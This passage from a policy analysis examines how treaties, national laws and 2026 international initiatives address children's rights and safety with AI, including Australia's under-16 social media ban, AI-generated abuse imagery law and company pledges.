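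A supporter of the ban could answer that companies have had years to make their services safe, and that children should not have to wait. Rights groups could reply that a ban may leave children less safe when it fails. On many services, protections for teenagers depend on the platform knowing the user's age. A thirteen-year-old who has passed as an adult gets an adult's settings, and one who watches without an account may get no parental controls. The platform also has less reason to build features for children who are not supposed to be there. This is a serious objection, given how many Australian children have stayed.

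Safer design doesn't avoid age checks altogether, however. The Global Online Safety Regulators Network's *Position Statement Age Assurance and Online Safety Regulation* (2026) argues that services need to know whether a user is a child to help protect children. A platform could avoid checking ages by giving everyone the same protections, but adults would object to some of them. Still, a mistake about age does less harm under a design rule than under a ban. If a service wrongly takes a 17-year-old for 15, she would lose her account under a ban, while a design rule might only turn off her notifications until she proves her age. An imperfect check is therefore easier to justify for adjusting settings than for excluding people.

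This matters even more for AI, because a ban on general chatbots would remove homework help along with the risks. A stricter limit is easier to defend for an app that offers little besides romantic conversation, and it would come closer to meeting the Joint Statement's test of necessity and proportionality.

Governments can also combine the two approaches. The Express Tribune reports that Australia has introduced a separate digital safety bill that would let users switch off social media algorithms.

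### What evidence would decide it?

The regulator plans to keep publishing results until 2028. They will show how Australian children's lives change under the ban, but not how they would have changed without it. Comparing children just under and just over 16 may not isolate the ban's effect, even though they are alike in most other ways, because those just under 16 are the banned children most likely to pass a face check. Comparing Australian 12- and 13-year-olds with children of the same age in a similar country without a ban would probably work better.

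Researchers should measure sleep, mental health, bullying, friendships and whether children ask for help, and report the results separately for isolated children, because an average improvement could hide serious harm to a few. Researchers would also need to know which children had stopped using social media. If wellbeing doesn't improve while four in five under-16s are still using it, supporters of a ban can say Australia never properly tried one.

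Safer design should be tested too. A platform could turn off infinite scrolling and late-night notifications for a random half of its teenage users and compare the two groups after six months. If these changes brought most of the benefit of leaving social media, it would be hard to argue that a ban is necessary. If they made no difference but children who had left were clearly doing better, the case for a minimum age would be much stronger. Either way, regulators should publish how often each type of age check fails for each age from 14 to 17.

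## Is anyone legally bound to do what it asks?

The Joint Statement is not legally binding on governments or companies, so ignoring its 55 recommendations would not in itself break any law. But several of them repeat duties that states already have under treaties, and a government that ignored those could be violating a treaty. Most of these duties come from the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which binds its 196 parties.

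| Recommendation | Existing duty under the Convention |
|---|---|
| 1(a), pass laws and take other measures | Article 4 |
| 4(d), keep limits on access to information lawful and necessary | Article 13 |
| 5(a), protect children's privacy | Article 16 |
| 6(a), treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration | Article 3 |
| 7(a), make AI accessible to all children | Article 2, on discrimination |
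| 8(a), hear children on decisions that affect them | Article 12 |

In each case the statement adds new detail about AI to a general treaty duty. Article 12, for example, probably does not oblige anyone to have children review AI models. The recommendation on emotional attachment has no obvious treaty duty behind it, but other recommendations arguably do. Articles 32 and 36 protect children from exploitation, economic or otherwise, and a lawyer could argue that training a model on a child's photographs without consent is exploitation, though the treaty dates from 1989 and was not written with anything like this in mind.

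The endnotes in ITU's text cite treaties next to reports and guidelines, so they don't help readers tell duties from advice. For example, the two notes on recommendation 1(e) cite an article of the Council of Europe's AI convention and then UNICEF's toolbox for impact assessments.

Even where a treaty duty exists, a child can't always go to court over it. Judges in some countries apply the Convention directly, while in others parliament must first make it national law. Scotland did so in 2024, and *The UNCRC requirements*, a schedule to its act, reproduces the treaty provisions that public authorities must respect. A family could use the act against a public body that chose a harmful AI tutor for its schools, but generally not against the company that sold it.

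### What do companies owe?

Human rights treaties bind states, and companies have to follow them only where a state has written them into its own law. Otherwise, companies have the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed but which are also soft law. Under them, a company should find out how its activities affect people's rights, act on what it finds, check whether this worked and tell the public about it. A company whose business could cause severe harm should report formally. This partly makes up for recommendation 3(e) not requiring publication.

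The Joint Statement takes 3(a) almost word for word from the first two Guiding Principles, but it changes "must" to "should". Under the first principle, states "must protect" people against abuse by companies and other third parties, while in ITU's current text of the statement they "should protect" children. The Guiding Principles use "must" because states already have this duty under human rights treaties, so "should" makes an existing duty look optional.

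### The United States

The United States has not ratified the Convention, although it helped write it. According to Human Rights Watch (2009), the United States proposed text or amendments for 38 of the 40 substantive articles. Madeleine Albright signed the treaty for the United States in February 1995, but no president has sent it to the Senate, where two thirds would have to approve it.

The United States has joined two of the Convention's three optional protocols, both of which are open to countries that have only signed the Convention. The United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child* records that the country ratified the protocol on the sale of children on 23 December 2002, on the understanding that it "assumes no obligations" under the Convention itself. The United States is also a party to the ILO's 1999 treaty on the worst forms of child labour,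 which bans the use of children to make pornography. The Joint Statement cites this treaty.

The Committee can therefore review how the United States deals with sexual exploitation and child soldiers, but not its record on children's privacy or their right to be heard. At one such review, Richard Visek of the State Department told the Committee that the country had a robust system of laws, which often served as a model for others (UN Geneva, 2017).

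If the United States ratified the Convention, the effect on American AI companies would be limited. The Convention wouldn't bind OpenAI or Google directly, and both already have to obey the laws of other countries where they offer their services. The Senate also usually attaches conditions to human rights treaties that stop people from relying on them in American courts.

The gap matters most for children in countries that can't compel foreign companies to act. A small country may have good laws but no practical way to inspect the records of a company in California or change how its chatbot works. Only the American government could easily do that. If the United States were a party to the Convention, the Committee could at least ask it in public what it expects of its companies abroad.

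### Do treaties cover AI-made images?

Recommendation 4(b) asks states to criminalise abuse material that AI has generated or altered. Whether a treaty already requires this depends mostly on whether the picture shows a real child.

The 2000 Optional Protocol on the sale of children defines "child pornography", the older term it uses, as "any representation, by whatever means, of a child" taking part in explicit sexual activity, whether the activity is real or "simulated". The definition also covers depictions of a child's sexual parts that serve a mainly sexual purpose. "By whatever means" is broad enough to cover AI-generated images, and "simulated" means that the activity need not have happened. So a fake sexual image of a real girl almost certainly meets the definition.

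The protocol may not cover a realistic picture of a child who doesn't exist, because the picture may not be a representation "of a child". In its 2019 guidelines on the protocol, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child said it was "deeply concerned" about such images but only encouraged states to outlaw them. The Committee used "must" for other offences in the same guidelines, which suggests it didn't think the protocol required states to ban these images.

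The protocol has other gaps:

- It requires states to punish possession only for purposes such as distribution or sale. The Committee strongly recommends that they punish mere possession too.
- The United States, Belgium, Denmark, Malaysia and Sweden have declared that they take "any representation" to mean a visual one. That leaves out AI-generated stories and sound recordings.
- It doesn't mention grooming, although the Committee thinks grooming may fall under the protocol in some cases, for instance when the offender produces abuse material.

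The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, would close most of these gaps. The final text is in the European Commission's *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). Article 14 requires states to criminalise possessing, accessing and financing abuse material, as well as making and distributing it. It defines this as visual material that shows "any person under 18 years of age". The definition appears to include invented children, because a later paragraph lets states limit the offence to material that shows "an existing person".

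That option seriously weakens the treaty, because a state that used it could leave fully synthetic images legal and still comply. Prosecutors there might also have to prove that the child in a picture is real, which will get harder as image generators improve.

| Material | Optional Protocol (2000) | UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake sexual image of a real child | Distribution is a crime, but mere possession need not be | Distribution and possession are crimes |
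| Realistic image of an invented child | The Committee encourages a ban | A crime, unless the state limits the offence to existing people |
| AI-written story or AI-made audio | Probably covered, but some states accept only visual material | Each state decides |

States may also exempt sexual images that children make of themselves, and some consensual images that stay private between the people in them. These exceptions are presumably meant to protect teenagers who send each other pictures. They wouldn't help a boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate, since she neither made it nor agreed to it. The Committee's 2019 guidelines would help him more, because they recommend that specialised systems deal with child offenders and send them to therapy where appropriate, without giving them a criminal record.

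Article 15 makes online grooming a crime in its own right. It would cover an offender who had a chatbot write his messages, because he would still be communicating with a child in order to commit an offence, but it wouldn't cover a companion chatbot that began a sexual conversation with a child by itself, since the crime requires intent. The treaty also doesn't oblige states to ban AI models adapted to make abuse material, as its article on programs designed for crime, Article 11, covers only hacking and similar offences. The UK's new offence of possessing or supplying AI models adapted to make abuse material goes further than the treaty.

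An older treaty, the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime, is already in force and has parties outside Europe. It covers realistic images that represent a minor, so it can apply to fully synthetic ones, but states can opt out of this part. The United States joined on the condition that it would apply this part only as far as its constitution allows.

So the treaties protect real children in fake images fairly well, but leave each state to decide how to treat images of invented children. Differences between national laws can help offenders, because some countries prosecute their citizens for offences abroad only if the act was also a crime where it took place. A citizen of such a country could make synthetic images somewhere they are legal and face no charge on returning home. The Committee wants these countries to drop the condition for crimes under the protocol.

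### Are the newer treaties in force?

Neither the UN Convention against Cybercrime nor the Council of Europe's AI convention is in force. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reported on 4 December that 96 countries had signed the cybercrime treaty but only three had ratified it. The signatories include Australia, Canada, the UK and two thirds of EU members, but not the United States. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*. Countries can sign it until 31 December 2026.

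Interest in the treaty is still growing. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* shows that India, Indonesia, the Netherlands and Norway signed in September 2026. But many countries have to change their criminal law before they can ratify it.

Only two of the three countries that have ratified the treaty have accepted its main provisions on children. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit* lists the ratifications as Qatar on 4 February 2026, Azerbaijan on 15 April and Vietnam on 17 April. Qatar declared that articles 14, 15 and 16 do not bind it because they contradict Islamic law, its own legislation and its social values. Articles 14 and 15 cover abuse material and grooming. The declaration doesn't make abuse material legal in Qatar, which is a party to the Optional Protocol.

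The treaty could still do a lot of good in countries with weak laws. WeProtect Global Alliance welcomes it in *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* because several countries still don't criminalise possessing or distributing abuse material of any kind. A basic law on possession would probably matter more to children there than a special rule about AI.

The Council of Europe's AI convention needs far fewer ratifications. The encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* puts the threshold at five, three of which must come from Council of Europe members. Only the EU has ratified so far, on 15 May 2026 at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so all three member ratifications are still missing. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial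 Intelligence and Human Rights* listed twenty states that had signed but not ratified, including the United States, the UK, Canada and Japan.

Under the treaty, parties are to take due account of children's needs and vulnerabilities. But governments can choose whether to apply its principles directly to companies, as Norway has said it will, or deal with the risks from companies in some other way. The EU declared that it will apply the treaty to companies through its AI Act, so the ratification probably changes little for companies in the EU.

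### National and EU law

In February 2026 UNICEF called on all governments to extend their definitions of child sexual abuse material to include AI-generated content, and to criminalise creating, procuring, possessing and distributing such material. The EU, the UK, the United States and Australia already do much of this through laws that predate today's image generators.

The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse covers "realistic images" of a child, and member states had to adopt matching laws by December 2013. They may exempt a realistic picture of an invented child if its maker keeps it for private use, used no real abuse material to produce it and creates no risk that it will spread. This exemption resembles the one Nathalie Meurens objected to in Tbilisi. It is especially awkward for AI images, because the person who makes one often can't know whether the model was trained on photographs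 of real victims. The European Commission proposed a replacement for the directive in February 2024.

In the UK, the Protection of Children Act 1978 has covered "pseudo-photographs" since the 1990s. These are images that look like photographs, however they were made, and the child in them need not exist. Australia's Criminal Code also covers representations of someone who only appears to be under 18.

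American law is less settled because of the constitutional right to free speech. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on sexual images that merely appeared to show a child. Congress responded in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which covers altered images of identifiable children and computer-made images that look just like real ones. But defendants can argue that no real child was used to make an image, and prosecutors then have to rely mainly on obscenity law. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-made images at home because the constitution protects private possession of obscene material. The government appealed. Fake images of identifiable children don't raise the same difficulty.

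Recommendation 3(b), on legal responsibility for harm, is harder to compare, because each country's general rules on negligence and defective products may also apply to AI. The clearest change is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage. Parents would have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The directive covers only products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

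The UK and Australia rely more on regulators. Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 also provides for large fines. These fines can change how a company behaves, but the money doesn't go to the child.

In the United States, families mostly have to sue under ordinary state law, as the parents of Adam Raine did. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects services from liability for what their users post, but courts have not settled whether it also covers what a company's own chatbot writes. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

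None of the four has a general law that requires the child rights impact assessments in 3(e). The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest for large platforms. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they pose, including to the rights of the child, and pay for an independent audit every year. This is stricter than 3(e), which allows companies to audit themselves. The EU's AI Act also bans AI that exploits people's age to distort their behaviour in a seriously harmful way. Some of its duties for high-risk systems don't start until 2027 or later.

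The UK's Online Safety Act requires services that children are likely to use to assess the risk of harmful content. This is narrower than a child rights impact assessment, because a company could meet the requirement by blocking far too much. The Act also mainly covers search engines and services where users share content with each other, so as passed in 2023 it was poorly suited to chatbots that talk to one child alone. An Australian industry standard requires generative AI services that could produce abuse material to build in safeguards against it. The US Congress does not appear to have passed any comparable general duty, though some states have rules for companion chatbots.

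| | Criminalising AI-made abuse material: 4(b) | Company liability: 3(b) | Assessment and safety duties: 3(e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 2011 directive: in force, with an optional exception for private use | Product Liability Directive (2024): applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Digital Services Act: in force for the largest platforms since 2023 and for others since February 2024. AI Act ban on exploiting age: in force since February 2025 |
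| UK | Protection of Children Act 1978, as amended: in force | Fines under the Online Safety Act 2023: in force | Children's safety duties under the same Act: in force since July 2025 |
| United States | PROTECT Act (2003): in force, with constitutional limits on fully synthetic images | Mostly state law. Take It Down Act removal duty: in force since 19 May 2026 | No general federal duty. California's audits for companion chatbots start in July 2027 |
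| Australia | Criminal Code: in force | Fines under the Online Safety Act 2021: in force | Industry standard covering generative AI: in force since December 2024 |

The countries in the table are rich and have experienced regulators, so the table is weak evidence about the rest of the world. It shows that these governments have found it much easier to punish people who make abuse images than to impose duties on the companies whose products can make them. A likely reason is that hardly anyone defends the offenders, while companies can argue that a new duty will cost money and slow them down.

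### Does soft law matter?

Supporters of soft law can point to the Convention itself. The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding Declaration of the Rights of the Child in 1959, and Poland based its first draft of the Convention on it in 1978. The Guiding Principles also helped to shape binding law, a 2024 EU directive that requires very large companies to look for and deal with human rights abuses in their business.

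The Joint Statement could also affect how the Committee questions governments. Every party to the Convention has to report regularly to the Committee, which co-signed the statement. The Committee can ask a government whether it requires companies to assess AI products and then criticise the answer in public. It can't force the government to act, but an opposition party or a children's commissioner can use the criticism to press for action at home.

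Courts sometimes use texts that don't bind them. When the US Supreme Court abolished the death penalty for crimes committed by under-18s in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), it cited the Convention in support, although the United States had not ratified it. Scotland's 2024 act allows courts to consider the Committee's general comments when they interpret children's rights. The Joint Statement would probably carry less weight than a general comment, because most of its signatories have no authority to interpret the Convention.

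Governments seem to believe such texts have some force. The United States complained about "policy-oriented language" at the January meeting, and it probably wouldn't have done so if it thought the wording made no difference.

The case against soft law is that it lets governments look active while they put off anything binding. A minister under pressure over chatbots can welcome the Joint Statement, promise to study it and introduce no bill. A company can look active in much the same way by publishing a set of principles. Thirty years passed between the 1959 declaration and the Convention, and a child who is ten now will be an adult in eight years. Binding law can be delayed too, as when the EU postponed its 2024 directive before any company had to comply.

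This is a fair criticism of governments that do nothing else, but a quick treaty could be worse, because one that began with child safety could end up helping governments prosecute their critics. States are already discussing an additional protocol to the UN cybercrime convention, which is not yet in force, and a UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate one. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that Brazil has raised violence against women and children that involves technology. But China wants to make it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI, and Russia's much longer list includes extremism and offences involving "historical content". Propp sees the talks as another chance for Russia to promote control of information.

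The EU, the UK, Norway and New Zealand want proof of a gap before they accept new offences. Anjum and Abdalla report that the UK would ask first whether the convention is insufficient and then whether other international rules leave a real gap. AI-made abuse material doesn't clearly pass this test, because Article 14 already covers it. The main gap is that countries may exclude material depicting children who don't exist, and those that want to keep this option would probably insist on it in a new protocol too.

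A government can close this gap on its own by outlawing realistic images of invented children and not using the treaty's exceptions. Company duties are a better subject for new binding rules, because the treaties mostly leave them to national laws, which differ widely. The cybercrime talks are a poor place to write those rules, because a criminal treaty is about punishing offenders, and most of what children need from AI companies is careful design and testing.

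## Has the statement had any effect?

A government can follow a UN statement without mentioning it, or cite one that didn't change its plans. The Joint Statement is more likely to have influenced a later decision if the decision-makers cited it or repeated its wording, or if its signatories were involved. An even more important question is whether the decision would probably have happened anyway. For example, Slovakia's bill on protecting children online addresses some of the same issues, but it grew out of round tables held months before the Joint Statement's launch.

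Similar wording is weak evidence of the Joint Statement's influence, because the statement borrows so much from the Convention and General comment No. 25. A minister who promises to listen to children about AI could have taken the idea from any of the three.

The best candidates for an effect are four international events in the second half of 2026.

| Date | Event | What was promised or proposed | Companies | Enforcement |
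|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | UN Secretary-General's call for an AI Child Safety Pledge | Safety testing before release, no sexual images of children, help for children in crisis | None named | None announced |
| 7 July | Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI | Guidance, shared evidence, a say for children | None named | None announced |
| 22 September | High-level meeting in New York | No new commitments reported | None named | None announced |
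| 10 November | Declaration and company charter at the Paris Peace Forum | Support for children's rights, and research on how AI affects children | OpenAI signed the charter | The charter is voluntary |

### Ten demands from campaigners

The clearest citations of the Joint Statement come from campaigners. In July 2026 more than 100 organisations, including Amnesty International, Child Helpline International and 5Rights, published an appeal to the governments meeting in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Euronews' *International group calls for AI safety measures for children* (2026) reported their argument that companies, not parents, should be responsible for children's safety. They also urged governments to act, saying that the Joint Statement and other texts had already settled the principles and that political will was missing.

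The appeal that CRIN and the other groups signed makes ten demands for new laws. Footnotes in the full version show which demands the groups based on the Joint Statement.

| Demand | Recommendations cited |
|---|---|
| Companies must show that AI affecting children is safe and respects their rights before it goes on the market | 1(e), 1(h), 3(e), 4(d) |
| Ban manipulative design, and training on children's data without consent | 5(d) |
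| Hold companies accountable when their products violate children's rights | None |
| End unlawful digital surveillance, particularly in shops and apps, schools and care | None |
| Oversee AI from development to use, and make companies follow high technical standards | 3(c), 3(d) |
| Close loopholes between countries and between types of AI | None |
| Make companies explain their terms of service in a way children can understand | None |
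| Give children and parents prompt remedies and child-friendly justice | 1(i), 5(a) |
| Support children's participation in governing and designing AI | 6(b), 8(a), 8(b) |
| Teach children how AI works and how companies profit from them | None |

All ten demands cite General comment No. 25, but only five cite the Joint Statement. The groups left the Joint Statement out even where it would have helped them, since 3(b) is about legal responsibility for harming children through AI. They may have preferred the general comment because it carries more legal weight. They would probably have made the same demands without the Joint Statement.

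The first two demands also go well beyond the recommendations they cite, none of which would require a company to prove anything before release. The second demand would ban chatbots that imitate people until their makers could show that the chatbots were safe, while the Joint Statement asks only for safeguards against unhealthy attachment. 5Rights Foundation's *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children* adds that companies should face "meaningful penalties" if they don't comply.

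The appeal calls the first demand "precertification", which would shift the burden of proof. At present, a regulator or a family usually has to show that a product is dangerous after children have started using it. The main difficulty is that developers often change their models, so a regulator would have to decide which changes need a new certificate. If every small repair needed one, companies might put off fixing faults.

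### The Secretary-General's pledge

UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, his opening speech on 6 July, called for an AI Child Safety Pledge. It has three rules for "any system a child can reach":

- No company should deploy an AI system accessible to children without safety testing designed for children and independent oversight.
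- Companies must not let their AI produce sexual images of children, and all of them must look for such images, report them and take them down.
- When a child shows signs of distress, the system must stop and connect the child to real human support.

The pledge's first rule is much stricter than the Joint Statement. Recommendation 3(e) allows a company to audit a chatbot after releasing it and to do all the checking itself. The pledge would require the company to test the chatbot before release, with independent oversight. The rule would also apply to nearly all consumer AI, because children can reach almost any chatbot that adults use.

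The third rule gives companies a job that the Joint Statement mostly leaves to states, calling on them to provide confidential reporting and psychological services. The rule is good, but it may be the hardest to follow. Showing a child a helpline number doesn't connect them to a person, and in some countries nobody would answer at three in the morning. A chatbot that stopped replying before someone else was available could leave the child more alone than before.

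In other ways the pledge is narrower than the Joint Statement. It does not cover personal data, discrimination, schooling or children's participation. Guterres had addressed the environment separately two weeks earlier, when he called on every major AI company to disclose the carbon, water and land footprint of its systems.

Guterres didn't say what would count as proof of safety or who would provide the oversight. He compared AI with medicines and toys, which are regulated very differently. A regulator has to approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it. In the EU, manufacturers can test most toys themselves if they follow the official standards, while the United States generally requires testing by an outside laboratory. A company could therefore support the pledge while hoping for something close to the European toy rules.

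Guterres named no company that had agreed to the pledge and no penalty for breaking it. It is unclear whether any company has formally joined since.

5Rights Foundation's *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit* says that Guterres echoed the Joint Statement's call for independent safety testing before AI reaches children, but the Joint Statement makes no such call. Guterres said only that he was building on the work of the UN, its member states and others. His own advisory panel is a more likely source, because his remark that no child should be a "guinea pig for unregulated AI" is closer to the panel's 2024 conclusion against experimenting on children, which the Joint Statement left out.

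5Rights also describes the new commitments as "a direct outcome" of its own advocacy. Its demands resemble the pledge's first rule, but the press reported the campaigners' appeal on the day of Guterres's speech, which his staff had presumably finished writing by then. If the group influenced him, it was probably through earlier lobbying.

### The coalition

France, Spain and UNICEF launched the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI the next day. This event has the closest link to the Joint Statement's signatories. Four of the six founding UN members listed in UN News' *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age* co-signed the statement: ITU, UNICEF, UNESCO and the UN human rights office.

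Nine of the 17 countries on the list are EU members: France, Spain, Italy, the Netherlands, Austria, Luxembourg, Bulgaria, Estonia and the Czech Republic. The other eight are Canada, Brazil, El Salvador, Kenya, Morocco, Japan, South Korea and Indonesia. The French government counted 18, and the extra one may be Sweden, which UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) names as a supporter. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based, are not on the list.

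The coalition's members promised to develop AI that is safe and respects children's rights, to exchange good practice, and to make sure that children's views "contribute significantly" to how AI is designed and governed, according to *Spain, together with around twenty countries and organisations, launches the International Coalition* (2026), published by La Moncloa, the Spanish prime minister's office. UNICEF adds that they will write practical guidance and help governments carry out their commitments. They plan to continue the work at the next Global Dialogue, in New York in 2027. None of this commits a country to passing a law by a given date. UN News says the members include technology companies but doesn't name any.

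The published accounts from UN News, UNICEF and the Spanish government don't mention the Joint Statement. UN News and the Spanish government do mention the Convention, and the Convention alone is enough to explain the promise to listen to children.

The coalition would very probably have formed without the statement. The French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026) presents it as a continuation of France's work as president of the G7 group of rich democracies. Spain had its own reasons, since its government was already negotiating a law to keep under-16s off social media and developing a digital wallet for age checks. The Paris Peace Forum, a French organisation that holds an annual conference on international cooperation, had also announced an earlier coalition on AI and children at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, a month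 before the Tbilisi conference discussed the first draft of the Joint Statement (Paris Peace Forum, 2025).

At most, the Joint Statement made it easier for the UN agencies to join. Four of them had already agreed on a common position, so they didn't have to negotiate one from the beginning.

### The meeting in New York

French President Emmanuel Macron and the leaders of Spain, Kenya and Australia chaired a meeting on children and AI during the UN General Assembly on 22 September. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told them that "voluntary commitments are not enough". Global Issues' *‘Ask us first’* (2026), which reprints a UN News report, says Türk wanted companies to assess human rights risks before releasing a product and to accept independent oversight.

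Türk was now asking for more than his office had when it signed the Joint Statement eight months earlier. This may simply be because he was free to say what he thought, whereas thirteen bodies had to agree on the Joint Statement.

His office and its partners had also surveyed more than 1,000 children in 49 countries. The children worried about fake images of real people, misuse of their data, and AI weakening creativity and replacing relationships with family, friends, teachers or therapists. The survey fits the Joint Statement's heading on participation and covers far more countries than the children's answers printed after Tbilisi. But the UN human rights office consulted children long before the Joint Statement existed.

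The meeting doesn't seem to have enlarged the coalition, which still had 17 countries according to the same report. Radio Prague International's *Czech Republic joins initiative to protect children from risks of AI* (2026) described the Czech Republic as a new member, but the country was already on the list in July. Australia helped chair the meeting although it wasn't on that list.

### What countries and companies signed in Paris

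News reports in November made it hard to tell who had promised what. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates was among dozens of countries to sign an AI safety declaration at the Paris Peace Forum on 10 November. This was probably Paris Peace Forum's *Children First Declaration* (2026), which the organisers launched that day at a summit on childhood. If so, "AI safety declaration" is misleading, because the text opens with child deaths, hunger, displacement and care in the first years of life, and treats the digital world as one concern among many. It describes its shared ambition as "country-led", leaving each government to decide how to pursue it.

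AI companies signed a different text, the *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), a charter on safer AI for children. The Élysée, the French president's office, published it in the name of the July coalition. Three of the charter's five parts are about research: a joint commitment to independent studies, the organisation of the programme, and how researchers will evaluate AI and publish their results.

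OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* confirms that the company signed and pledged $2 million for the research network. The researchers keep control of their conclusions, and the charter provides for publishing results even if they are negative or inconclusive. These safeguards matter because a company that pays for research on its own product has an interest in the results. French officials had also said that companies would give researchers access to data, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Macron sitúa la protección de menores ante la IA* (2026). The data could be more useful than the money, since outside researchers can rarely see how children use a chatbot. The officials also expected Anthropic to sign, but it is unclear whether it did.

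The charter may be much weaker on testing than Macron suggested. He told Les Echos that uses of AI that put children at risk should be banned, as quoted in Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). Le Courrier de France's *Enfants et IA* (2026) says he also announced that companies would accept the principle of "pre-certification" before giving children access to their models. It also says that the word "certification" doesn't appear in the charter, which leaves testing before release to the companies, "where relevant". Le Courrier de France is written entirely by AI, so its account of the charter needs checking against the full text, though it does fit the charter's emphasis on research. However, Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026) says that participants made "concrete commitments" to ensure prior testing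 of AI tools intended for children. Even that would be narrower than Guterres's rule, because many children use general chatbots that aren't intended for them.

If Macron did use the word "pre-certification", it more likely came from the campaigners' July appeal than from the Joint Statement, which doesn't contain the idea. OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026), published on 2 June, had proposed an international institute on AI safety for young people. The company would probably have supported some international scheme even if thirteen organisations had not signed the Joint Statement in January.

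The Paris Call for AI Safety, another text from the same week, isn't specifically about children. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised mechanisms for shutting AI systems down. Signing it doesn't mean that all four companies accepted the charter on children.

### What have the signatories done?

The Committee could do more than any other co-signatory to give the Joint Statement some force. After reviewing a country, it publishes concluding observations, which list concerns and recommendations that the government is expected to respond to in its next report. When these observations deal with the internet, they often cite General comment No. 25. It is unclear whether the Committee has cited the Joint Statement in any of its 2026 reviews. A recommendation, based on 3(e), that a government require impact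 assessments for AI would mean much more than a citation alone.

Recommendation 2(b) asks international organisations to create or strengthen a unit or contact point for children's rights and AI. It is also unclear whether any signatory has created a unit as a result. Some already had suitable staff. UNICEF has worked on AI and children since 2019, and UNICRI has a centre for AI, so they could reasonably say that they already complied. The recommendation would make more difference at a body such as the disarmament office, which doesn't normally specialise in children. The thirteen signatories could clear this up by each publishing the name of the person responsible.

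UNICEF has been the most visibly active of the signatories since January. It helped launch the coalition, held a workshop with companies on impact assessments, and hosted the September event on independent evaluation of AI. These activities fit the Joint Statement, but they also continue work that UNICEF began years earlier.

### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026, twelve days before the launch, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations. The list included the offices of two co-signatories, the Special Representative for Children and Armed Conflict and the Special Representative on Violence against Children. Both offices belong to the UN secretariat, so the United States had no separate membership to give up. For UN bodies, withdrawal meant ending US participation and funding as far as the law allowed.

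The withdrawal didn't stop either envoy from signing, and it came too late to affect the text, which is dated November 2025. It is unclear how much money the two offices have lost as a result. The United States also can't completely avoid the subjects they work on, because it has a permanent seat on the Security Council, which receives the UN's annual report on children and armed conflict.

In practice, the envoys probably have less access to the United States government, which is best placed to regulate the largest AI companies. The United States had also announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO, another co-signatory, at the end of 2026, though it did take part in ITU's January meeting. American companies can still make commitments without their government, as OpenAI did in Paris.
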